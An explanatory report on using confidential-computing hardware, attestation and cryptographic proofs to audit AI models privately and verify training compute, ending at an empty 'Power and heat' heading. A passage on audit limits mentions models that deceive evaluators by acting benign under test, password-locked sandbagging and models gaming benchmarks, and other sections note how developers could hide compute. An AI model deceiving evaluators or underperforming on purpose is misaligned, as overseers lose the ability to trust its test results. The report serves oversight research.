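# Hardware for Private AI Audits and Verified Compute Use: How It Works and What Has Been Shown

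## How a chip can protect a computation and vouch for it

Confidential computing is a way to run software on a machine whose operator can neither read nor alter the data being processed. The processor sets aside an isolated environment, called an enclave or a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts its memory. It can also sign a statement identifying the software loaded there, so that a remote user can decide whether to send it data. The usual customer is a company that rents computers in the cloud and does not want the cloud provider to read its records. NVIDIA brought the technique to AI chips in 2023 with its Hopper generation. Policy researchers now want to use it to check what AI developers do without making them reveal their secrets.

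Secrecy hinders most outside checks on AI. An evaluator who wants to test a proprietary model normally sends questions through the developer's online interface, which gives the developer those questions in plain text. If they end up in later training data, the test is spoiled. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. The evaluator could instead ask for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the test on its own computers. Developers rarely agree, because weights are very expensive to produce and anyone with a copy can run the model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret. A regulator, meanwhile, can see a data centre from the outside but not what the chips inside are computing,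 and the operator has good commercial reasons not to show it.

### Three uses, and who distrusts whom

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) set out the research agenda in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, sorting the field's unsolved technical problems by what a government or auditor needs to do (gain access, verify a claim, secure a system) and by the target (data, computing power, models, deployed products). They included three uses of protected hardware: giving outsiders access to models and datasets, verifying what computers were used for, and making audits verifiable. They called many of the tools they listed "hypothetical and speculative" and did not claim that anyone could build them.

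In private testing, an outsider examines a model or dataset without seeing it. With a model, the developer worries that the evaluator will leak the weights, and the evaluator worries that the developer will train on the test questions. With a dataset, the holder worries that the auditor will keep a copy, and the auditor worries that the holder will supply a cleaned-up version. Either side may also distrust the cloud company that owns the machine.

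Compute verification means checking how much computing power a developer used and for what. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide it into three increasingly difficult tasks. Compute accounting adds up the work done, for instance to see whether a training run passed 10^26 operations, the threshold at which a since-revoked US executive order required a report to the government. Workload classification distinguishes AI work from other work, or training from use of a finished model. Detailed workload verification establishes facts about the model or its data, such as whether the training set contained material on weapons. A regulator, an outside auditor or a rival state that has signed the same agreement does the checking, and the developer or data-centre operator being inspected does not want inspectors reading its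 code.

A certified audit is for people who did not witness it, such as customers, regulators and members of the public. When they read that a model passed a safety test, they have to trust that the developer submitted the same model it sells, that the auditor ran the test it describes, and that nobody edited the score. They may distrust both the developer and the auditor, so they need a record that ties a particular model to a particular test and its result.

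In every use, one party, the prover, makes a claim about its AI system or computers, and another party, the verifier, checks the claim.

### From a burned-in key to a signed report

Trask and colleagues describe two ways the operator of a computer can cheat its users. The operator can read their data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. Encryption guards against the first, but guarding against the second takes a longer series of steps that begins in the chip factory.

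During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the chip maker issues a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. The secret numbers and the fixed logic around them are the chip's root of trust. If the numbers leak, or if the chip maker mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, every later check is worthless.

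The chip protects memory with a separate key, which it creates each time an enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so an operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything that goes to disk.

These protections don't restrict what the software inside does, so a program in a perfectly sealed enclave could still send a copy of everything to the operator. The verifier therefore needs to know which program is running, and measurement is how it finds out. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware to the operating system's kernel and so on up to the application. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. The chip collects these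 measurements in a report and signs the report with its key. The signed report is called an attestation. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also uses the word more loosely, for technical assurances about a model's fairness or performance. A chip can't provide those assurances merely by listing the software it has loaded.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold: the hardware, the firmware and every layer of software in the enclave. A flaw in any one of these is enough to break the guarantee. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave whose builder has left remote login switched on, so that an administrator could log in after the chip had signed its report and change the program. Builders therefore remove the operating system's support for a keyboard, a screen and remote login, and restrict what the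 applications can send out.

A measurement is a long number that shows the enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but the verifier can't tell from the number alone which software it is. Reproducible builds solve this. If the developers publish the source code and a build process that always produces an identical file, anyone can rebuild the file, compute its hash and compare it with the measurement. A single honest person who does this and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

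Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers, because Intel and AMD keep the innermost code of their processors closed, so the verifier has to trust the vendor. Trask and colleagues argue that the damage is limited because the chip's report shows which version of that code is running, a verifier can refuse old versions, and a cloud operator cannot slip a special version to one victim, since every customer gets the same code. This reasonably addresses worries about the operator, but it doesn't help a verifier who distrusts the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the whole scheme assumes the manufacturer and the operator will not collude. An evaluator who worries about stray test questions can easily accept that assumption, but a government that has to rely on chips designed in a rival's country will find it much harder to accept.

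### One exchange, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to run secret test questions on a model in a rented cloud machine. The evaluator is the verifier in the following exchange.

1. One of the parties rents the machine and starts the enclave. In the scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, renting it brings only one privilege, the power to switch it off. During start-up the chip records its measurements, and the enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for communicating with the outside.
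2. The evaluator picks a random number that it has never used before (cryptographers call it a nonce) and sends it to the enclave with a request for a report.
3. The chip returns a signed report. It contains the measurements, the random number and the public half of the enclave's new communication key.
4. The evaluator checks the signature against the chip's certificate, then checks that certificate against the one above it, and so on up to the vendor's root certificate.
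5. The evaluator confirms that the random number is its own, and compares each measurement with the value it expects. It may have worked out those values by rebuilding the software, or got them from someone it trusts to have done so.
6. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts the questions so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them. If anything fails to match, it sends nothing.

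Each check stops a different fraud. An operator who imitates an enclave in ordinary software has no certified key to sign the report with. Changing the program before start-up produces a different measurement. An operator who saves a valid report and then changes the program cannot reuse that report, because it lacks the new random number. An operator could also forward the request to a genuine enclave running the original program elsewhere and present its report as their own, but the questions would then be encrypted to that enclave's key, and the operator could not read them.

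When a computation uses a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work), the first check includes a second one, of the GPU itself. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced this second check on NVIDIA's H100 by intercepting the messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. The checking software replaces the root certificate in the GPU's five-link certificate chain with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the one supplied, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then fetches the GPU's report and compares its 64 measurement records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of its driver and firmware.

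Commercial users can leave the whole check to NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service verifies the processor's and the GPU's evidence together before the enclave receives any secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model. This is convenient, but it means that one company makes the GPU, certifies it, publishes the reference values and decides whether the evidence passes. Trask and colleagues prefer that each participant run the check itself, which at least means the vendor doesn't make that final decision.

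The developer goes through the same steps before it sends its weights. Once both parties have verified the same enclave, they can compute something together that neither could safely compute alone. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each millionaire first checks that the enclave is running a program that will announce who is richer, delete everything and shut down, and then both upload their balances.

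Testing a commercial model is harder, because the developer may not want to show the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers. But the millionaires were safe only because both could read the program. To solve this, each side can black out parts of its code, while the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions are open source, and none can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can then be fairly confident that the developer's hidden code will not leak the test questions, even without seeing that code.

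### Process, machine and GPU enclaves

Enclaves differ in how much software they protect. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program, even from a hostile operating system. The trusted computing base is small and therefore easier to inspect, but programmers usually have to adapt their software to SGX.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system and runs on a shared physical one. Existing software runs inside it without changes. But the trusted computing base then includes an entire operating system, which someone has to measure, rebuild and keep free of security flaws.

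A GPU enclave extends one of these protected virtual machines onto the AI chip. The H100 was the first commercial GPU to offer this, and it needs a processor with TDX or AMD's equivalent. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before any of it reaches the GPU, and can fully configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine has therefore in effect broken into the GPU as well. Researchers have published a series of flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of these virtual machines.

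In confidential mode, a firewall in the H100 stops the host computer from reading the protected part of the GPU's memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte range of register addresses with the mode off and then on. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%. With the mode on, 1,042 fields remained readable. NVIDIA does not document them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they matter.

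NVIDIA also switches off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing, according to the company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). This precaution is sensible for a bank or a hospital but awkward for compute verification, because the accounting scheme that O'Gara and colleagues outline depends on meters that count clock cycles or something similar and sign the totals. A scheme built on the present confidential mode would need meters that the mode leaves running.

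### What each NVIDIA generation encrypts

Data in an AI server can be exposed in three main places: on the link between the processor and the GPU, in the GPU's memory, and on the links between GPUs, which NVIDIA calls NVLink. NVIDIA's current data-centre GPU generations, Hopper and its successor Blackwell, treat the three differently.

| Hardware | Link to the processor | GPU memory | Links between GPUs |
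|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted | Plain text behind a firewall | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Plain text behind a firewall | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted | No NVLink |

Both generations encrypt data sent between the processor and the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the software encrypts the data and places it in a shared staging area, from which the GPU copies and decrypts it. A counter changes the encryption with every message, so an attacker cannot reuse a recorded message. Blackwell hardware can also encrypt directly on the link if the processor and drivers support it, which makes the staging area unnecessary.

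Sources disagree about whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that data and weights stay encrypted throughout, including in GPU memory, but its list of encrypted paths includes only the processor link, the command channel and NVLink. Gu and colleagues say that data has to be in plain text in the H100's memory for the GPU to process it. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes the memory of the newer B300 as "firewalled, not encrypted". It cites Gu and colleagues for this, so it is not independent evidence, but its finding that work inside the GPU runs at almost full speed is consistent with unencrypted memory. NVIDIA's own white paper also supports this reading for both generations, saying that data enters the GPU's protected memory and the GPU decrypts it before processing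 it. The table therefore treats GPU memory as unencrypted.

The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for ordinary servers, may explain some of the confusion. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that this card does encrypt traffic between the GPU and its memory chips. Those chips are outside the GPU, so someone with a probe could reach the wires. The H100's memory is sealed in the same package as the processor, and reading it would mean cutting the package open, with a high risk of destroying it. NVIDIA says its protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks of this kind. That is probably acceptable to a cloud customer, but an inspector has more reason to worry, because the party under inspection owns the building and can take as long as it likes.

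The links between GPUs have changed most. Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve speed. It relies instead on giving one customer the whole server, with its eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, and it includes the switches in the attestation. Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic, but support arrived in stages. The release notes of August 2025 list confidential mode only for single Blackwell GPUs, while by mid-2026 NVIDIA was advertising it for up to eight GPUs on the B200 and B300. A B300 server can also be divided among several customers, who then share the switches. Yin and Wang got this working, but found that the attestation does not yet cover the software that manages the switches or the routing tables inside them, so a customer cannot verify how the operator has connected the GPUs.

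For private testing, eight GPUs are enough to hold many large models, but compute verification needs far more. O'Gara and colleagues put the clusters that train frontier models at more than 100,000 H100s, spread over thousands of machines. The 2025 release notes also list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode. This feature lets GPUs exchange data with a network directly instead of going through the processor's memory. For the newest generation, Rubin, NVIDIA describes a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors that forms a single protected domain. A training run of the size O'Gara and colleagues describe would still need well over a thousand such racks if each Rubin GPU did no more than an H100, and hundreds even if each did several times as much.

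### Designs, prototypes, pilots and routine use

People who say that this technology "works" can mean very different things, so it helps to fix four terms.

A design describes a system that nobody has built as a whole, though some of its parts may exist. One example is the compute-accounting scheme of O'Gara and colleagues, which came out of a workshop in August 2024. Its listed open questions include how to run enclaves across many machines at once and which measurements an adversary could not fake. A prototype is a working system that researchers have built and run themselves, usually on public models and data so that a leak would do no harm. It can show that the steps work together and how long they take.

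A pilot is a limited trial between separate organisations. In a 2026 pilot with Google DeepMind, outside evaluators ran private test questions on one of the company's proprietary models inside an H100 enclave. Unlike a laboratory test, a pilot shows whether lawyers and security teams on both sides will agree to put real secrets into the machine.

Confidential computing on GPUs is in routine use as a product, meaning that customers depend on it in their ordinary business. NVIDIA's examples include Deepgram and Fortanix, which use it to keep voice model weights and customers' audio encrypted on the customers' own premises, and Dell and SpaceXAI, which protect model weights in a similar way. Although the list comes from a vendor, it shows companies trusting enclaves with valuable models on hardware they do not control. All of these examples use enclaves to keep models or data secret, and none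 requires a regulator or a rival to believe a developer's account of what its computers have been doing.

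## What an attestation proves and what it leaves open

An attestation can support the narrow claim that particular software, given particular inputs, produced a particular output on a genuine chip. The chip measures only the software it loads, so in an audit the program inside the enclave has to hash the model file and the test file itself. It writes those hashes and the score into a record, then puts a hash of the record into a small field that the chip reserves for the program's own data. The chip signs that field along with its measurements. A verifier who has checked the program's source code can then conclude that the model and test files matching the recorded hashes produced the recorded score.

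Customers and governments want to draw wider conclusions from an attestation, such as "this deployed system passed a sound audit" or "this company trained nothing above the limit". Both conclusions require further premises, few of which a chip can establish.

### From a genuine score to a sound audit

An enclave will run a bad test as reliably as a good one, so the test itself has to measure what matters. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking of any safety evaluation what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* asks much the same about GPQA, a respected set of science questions, and finds that people often use it to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. An attested GPQA score could be misused in the same way.

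The science of measuring AI risk is weakest for the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to game the existing benchmarks. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. If that is right, better hardware would make results harder to forge without making them more informative.

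A model may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a model capable of deception could look benign in a test and behave differently once deployed, if it can tell the two apart. A developer could produce a similar effect by training the model to fail certain questions unless the prompt contains a password. In both cases the hash is correct and the score is genuine, because the problem is in the weights. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Enclaves could help, since an evaluator's program could examine the weights without taking them out of the enclave.

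Another open question is whether the audited model is the one in use. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit a model to an auditor at least a week before release, but calls checking whether it closely matches the released version "a nontrivial problem". Attestation can help if the machines that serve customers also run enclaves and report the hash of the model they load. But developers often convert weights to a lower numerical precision to save money, and the converted file has a new hash. The verifier can't tell from the hash whether the developer made a minor conversion or swapped in another model. A match at release also wouldn't cover earlier use inside the company, where some of the most severe risks may arise, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

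An audit's output must not leak secrets either. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of language models offered as services, including studies of attacks that steal weights or recover training data through the ordinary interface. An enclave that releases a model's full answers may therefore release some of what it was meant to protect. A developer would rather release only a pass or a fail, but an auditor who sees nothing else cannot notice that, for example, half the answers failed because of a formatting error.

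Finally, the published result must not be the best of many runs. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of passing a noisy test. If the developer runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The attestation for that pass will still be valid. Registering each run in a public log before it starts would help, provided the developer could not practise on the same test elsewhere.

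### A passed test, a new prompt and a filter

Suppose a model refuses 98% of the dangerous requests in an attested test. A month later, the developer keeps the same weights but changes the system prompt (the instructions placed before every conversation) and adds an output filter (a separate program that can withhold a reply before the user sees it).

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) represents a model's output as *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *W* is the weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the random seed used to choose words. The prompt includes the system prompt and the user's question. A developer who changes the system prompt therefore changes an input to *F*, while a filter changes what happens to *y* afterwards.

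| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| These weights, with the old prompt, refused 98% of the test requests | Yes, as a record of a past event |
| The service still uses the tested weights | True here, but the test record cannot show it; the serving machine must attest to the same hash |
| The model refuses 98% of the test requests with the new prompt | Unknown until someone repeats the test |
| Users see no more dangerous replies to the test requests than before | Unknown with the new prompt; yes with the filter alone, if it can only withhold replies |
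| The service answers ordinary questions as well as before | Unknown, since either change could affect it |

The new prompt undermines the audit more than the filter does. According to Zhou and colleagues, current models have no mechanism to enforce a boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's question and text from outside documents. The model receives all of it as one sequence, so new instructions can change any reply. A filter could add a dangerous reply if it can rewrite text, but not if it can only withhold replies.

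Zhou and colleagues also give a formal condition for a service to match the model the customer paid for. For every input *x* in the customer's workload, the distribution of the service's replies, *S*(*x*), must be within a small distance ε of the distribution of the promised model's replies, *M*\*(*x*). A test covers only a sample of inputs, and it provides evidence about *S* only if the auditor tested the whole service.

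The developer could therefore repeat the test on the complete system, or attest to the prompt and filter along with the weights. The laboratory prototype Attestable Audits produces this kind of record for test results, and another prototype, Proof-of-Guardrail, does so for the safety filter around a model.

### Chips that nobody declared

A limit on training is harder to verify because it is a claim that something did not happen anywhere. A developer's total compute is

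*C*(total) = *C*(declared) + *C*(undeclared)

and attested meters can establish only *C*(declared). However accurate they are, the verifier needs separate evidence about the rest. This is the completeness problem.

A developer with 100,000 H100s could leave fewer than a third of them off its declaration and pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations on those chips in 100 days, while the declared chips' reports would all be genuine. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so roughly 29,000 of them would reach the threshold in that time.

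A complete list of chips would not be enough either. The record has to cover all of each chip's time, because a chip that attested to its work all week could run with confidential mode switched off at the weekend. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers could also spread work across several data centres or cloud companies, making the total hard to see. They also describe how supposedly separate clusters could train the same model on different data, with a few compromised devices passing averaged updates between the clusters. The developer would then have to tamper with only those few devices. Training methods that need less communication would make this easier. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes a paper on how far distributed training threatens compute governance and on possible countermeasures.

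Evidence that every chip has been accounted for has to come from outside the chips. A handful of companies design and make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could start from sales records and try to trace each chip. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. But they also cite evidence that smugglers have diverted AI chips on a large scale to countries under export controls, so sales records alone would not be enough.

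*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers physical inspections, which could start immediately but require access to data centres. Inspectors can count chips only in buildings they know about. Network taps, which monitor traffic between machines, could expose unreported work in a declared building but not in a secret one.

### A hash of the training data

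If a training program hashes its data as it loads, the attestation can show which file the program read. The hash does not show whether the file is lawful or harmless. A developer's right to train on a book depends on licences and the law, neither of which is in the file. A regulator also cannot enforce a ban on a harmful document by its hash alone, because a developer could evade the ban by changing one character.

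To find out whether a dataset contains instructions for making weapons, an auditor has to run a program over the data, perhaps inside an enclave. If the program finds nothing, the attestation can show that result, but how reassuring it is depends on how well the program recognises such text. On a large cluster, it is also difficult to verify that the finished model was trained on that dataset, because developers split training so that only some GPUs handle the input data. O'Gara and colleagues list reliable dataset verification under these conditions as an open research question.

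### What the alternatives ask each side to trust

Evaluators and developers can protect their secrets without enclaves. The methods below differ in what each side has to take on trust.

| Method | The developer must trust | The evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a no-logging promise | The evaluator to keep its findings confidential | The developer to delete the questions and test the right model |
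| On-site access | The evaluator's staff with what they see | The developer to show them everything relevant |
| Enclave | The chip maker and the software in the enclave | The chip maker and the software in the enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and its software to hide the weights | The same cryptography to guarantee the result, and the developer to keep the questions private |
| Secure multiparty computation | The cryptography and its software, and often the evaluator to follow the protocol | The same, and the developer to supply the right model |

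Contracts are cheap and need no special hardware, but a breach may never be discovered. An evaluator who later sees a suspiciously good score can rarely prove that the developer kept the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on developers' security and often overlooked evaluators' privacy, and that without this privacy it is hard to trust an evaluation's independence or results.

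Evaluators with on-site access can check much that attestation cannot cover. Apollo Research wants "embedded evaluators" to have the same access as employees, partly because many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every deployment. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outsiders access to their operations, and raises the question of how to make the results useful. An enclave could still protect the evaluator's test questions during such a visit, but people outside the company would have to trust the evaluator's judgement about everything else.

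#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. A language model's developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. After the model replies to a prompt, the developer computes a proof that the committed weights produced that reply to that prompt. Anyone with the proof can check it without the weights and without trusting the chip that ran the model.

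Producing such proofs was recently far too slow for large models, though some estimates exaggerated the time needed. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an extrapolation that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 18 days for a model with 13 billion parameters. The extrapolation counted 803 seconds for every token, but one proof can cover a whole text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran the same system, zkLLM, on an input of 2,048 tokens, and the results implied a total proving time of about 25.5 minutes for a 32-layer model.

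Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype built with outside researchers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports its speed on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token. One H100 processed about 110 tokens per second, and checking a proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. That is too much for most everyday use, but one H100 could process 1,000 test items of that length in under three hours.

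Solberg, who built the competing system Sable, points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also does not check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where it stops. On a single GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable also replaces the model's usual arithmetic with exact integers, and the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. An audit of the integer version therefore doesn't fully apply to the model users get, unless the developer serves the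 integer version.

Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 130.6 seconds on a 512-token challenge for the largest model it tested, which had 13 billion parameters. Training a large model involves trillions of tokens.

Even a fast proof would not keep an evaluator's questions secret, because the developer needs the questions to compute the proof. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But completeness is a problem here too, because a developer can choose not to prove the computations it wants to hide.

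#### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. In a simple version, the owner of a secret number *w* picks a random number *r*, then gives *r* to one computer and *w* − *r* to another. If the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed size, each share looks random on its own. The computers can add two secrets by adding their shares, but multiplying two secrets takes extra work and communication, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

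Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this method can hide both the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. It is also very slow. Zhou and colleagues cite about five minutes per token for PUMA running a model with 7 billion parameters. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the running time of an earlier leading method by about a quarter, but on BERT-large, a 2018 language model with roughly 340 million parameters, and with an input of only 128 tokens. The secrecy guarantee in *FuseFSS* assumes that both parties follow the protocol. Unless the parties add a commitment to the weights, a developer could still supply a safer model than the one it sells.

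The developer has to agree to whichever technical method an evaluator prefers. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences and found that customers could not on their own adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider.

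## Measurements of compute use in running clusters

Laws that regulate AI by training compute depend on figures that developers report themselves. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none of the three had set up an independent technical way to check a developer's figure or confirm that the developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

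Outside estimates of these figures have been poor. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress.

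backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since smaller clusters that nobody monitors might soon be able to train dangerous models. In a reply, the commenter Vladimir Nesov said that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and revised an earlier estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training text for each. The new guess was 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the new assumptions give about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the old figure. Both sets of assumptions had looked reasonable from outside, but they fall on opposite sides of 10²⁶.

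In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published a breakdown of how it allocates its compute and said it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor such numbers. Those evaluators, or a regulator with similar access, could use the methods below on existing chips.

### Counting chip-hours

An auditor who can see a cloud company's records doesn't have to guess how many chips a developer rented or for how long. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose calculating each customer's compute from four quantities:

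compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The peak is the chip's maximum speed according to its maker, and utilisation is the share of that speed that the job actually reaches. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100's peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds:

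9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 20,000 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is six times the EU threshold, and no plausible error in the utilisation would bring it below 10²⁵ FLOP. Closer to a threshold, a small error could change whether the total falls above or below it. A developer with 4,000 chips over the same 90 days would reach 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation but only 0.9 × 10²⁵ at 30%. The 20,000-chip cluster would pass 10²⁶ FLOP at 65% utilisation.

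Bills don't show utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that a cloud company that can't measure it could assume a default value or work it out from power consumption. A fixed default would favour developers with efficient software. If the default were 30% and a developer achieved 45%, the official figure for compute use would be a third too low. Signed counters on the chips could measure the work directly, but versions good enough for governance are still only designs.

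The peak is uncertain too, because it depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips. The same number of billed chip-hours could therefore correspond to very different FLOP counts, so an auditor would need to know which format the developer used.

An auditor can avoid both problems by assuming the worst case. Even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, 600 H100s cannot reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so billing records alone can clear a customer of that size, provided it has no other chips. The worst case is less useful for larger customers, because the EU threshold applies to the training of one model. A bill covers everything the customer ran, including failed runs, small experiments and serving finished models.

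Cloud companies already collect most of the data for these calculations. Ansari lists chip types, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and network traffic, which companies use for billing and detecting fraud. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. Under a proposal by Egan and Heim, which Ansari describes, companies would track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

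Avellar and Grunewald's version would audit cloud companies abroad that buy American chips, in case the US government limits how much computing they may sell to certain customers. Each company would total every customer's use from its allocation logs and bills, compare the sum of those totals with the chip-hours it billed, and report twice a year to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated actor could evade it, but this is their judgement because nobody has tested the method.

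A weakness of this procedure is that the cloud company carries out every step, so an auditor who receives only the final report relies on the company's arithmetic and honesty. The auditor could instead ask for the underlying logs and compare them with the customers' own payment records, which the company can't alter by itself.

Two further gaps are harder to close. Customers can split their work among several cloud companies, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the companies catch this by sharing information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. A developer that owns its data centre doesn't receive cloud bills, so the auditor would have to start with the developer's own logs, which are easier to falsify because no second company holds a copy.

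### Telling training from other work

The accounting formula counts all computing the same way, so a verifier needs workload classification to tell whether a cluster was training a model, serving one or simulating the weather. Training has a recognisable pattern in which thousands of chips run under heavy load for weeks and exchange data at regular intervals.

Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI training from signals that don't reveal the developer's code or data. For a whole cluster, these signals are power consumption and network traffic, and for a single machine, they are how busy the chips' cores are and how much data moves in and out of memory. Ansari, citing earlier work by Heim and colleagues, reports that classifiers using data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, from a university computing cluster, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.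 Ansari also cites a RAND analysis for another possible signal, the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Neural networks consist largely of such operations.

A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so more than four-fifths of its alarms will be false. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a question to the customer, but much less so if it leads to an inspection.

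The people who ran the jobs in this dataset also had no reason to hide their work. Ansari found no systematic test of these classifiers against operators who disguise their training, for instance by adding dummy calculations or varying the load. Such disguises would probably slow the training, but without a test nobody knows by how much. Ansari therefore considers classification ready for clusters whose operators cooperate, but not yet for those whose operators resist. Accuracy also falls when a developer splits the training across several cloud companies.

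Changes in how developers train models may make training harder to detect, even when developers don't disguise it. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating text, which uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers. A classifier that has learned to recognise older training runs may not recognise reinforcement learning as training.

### Power and heat

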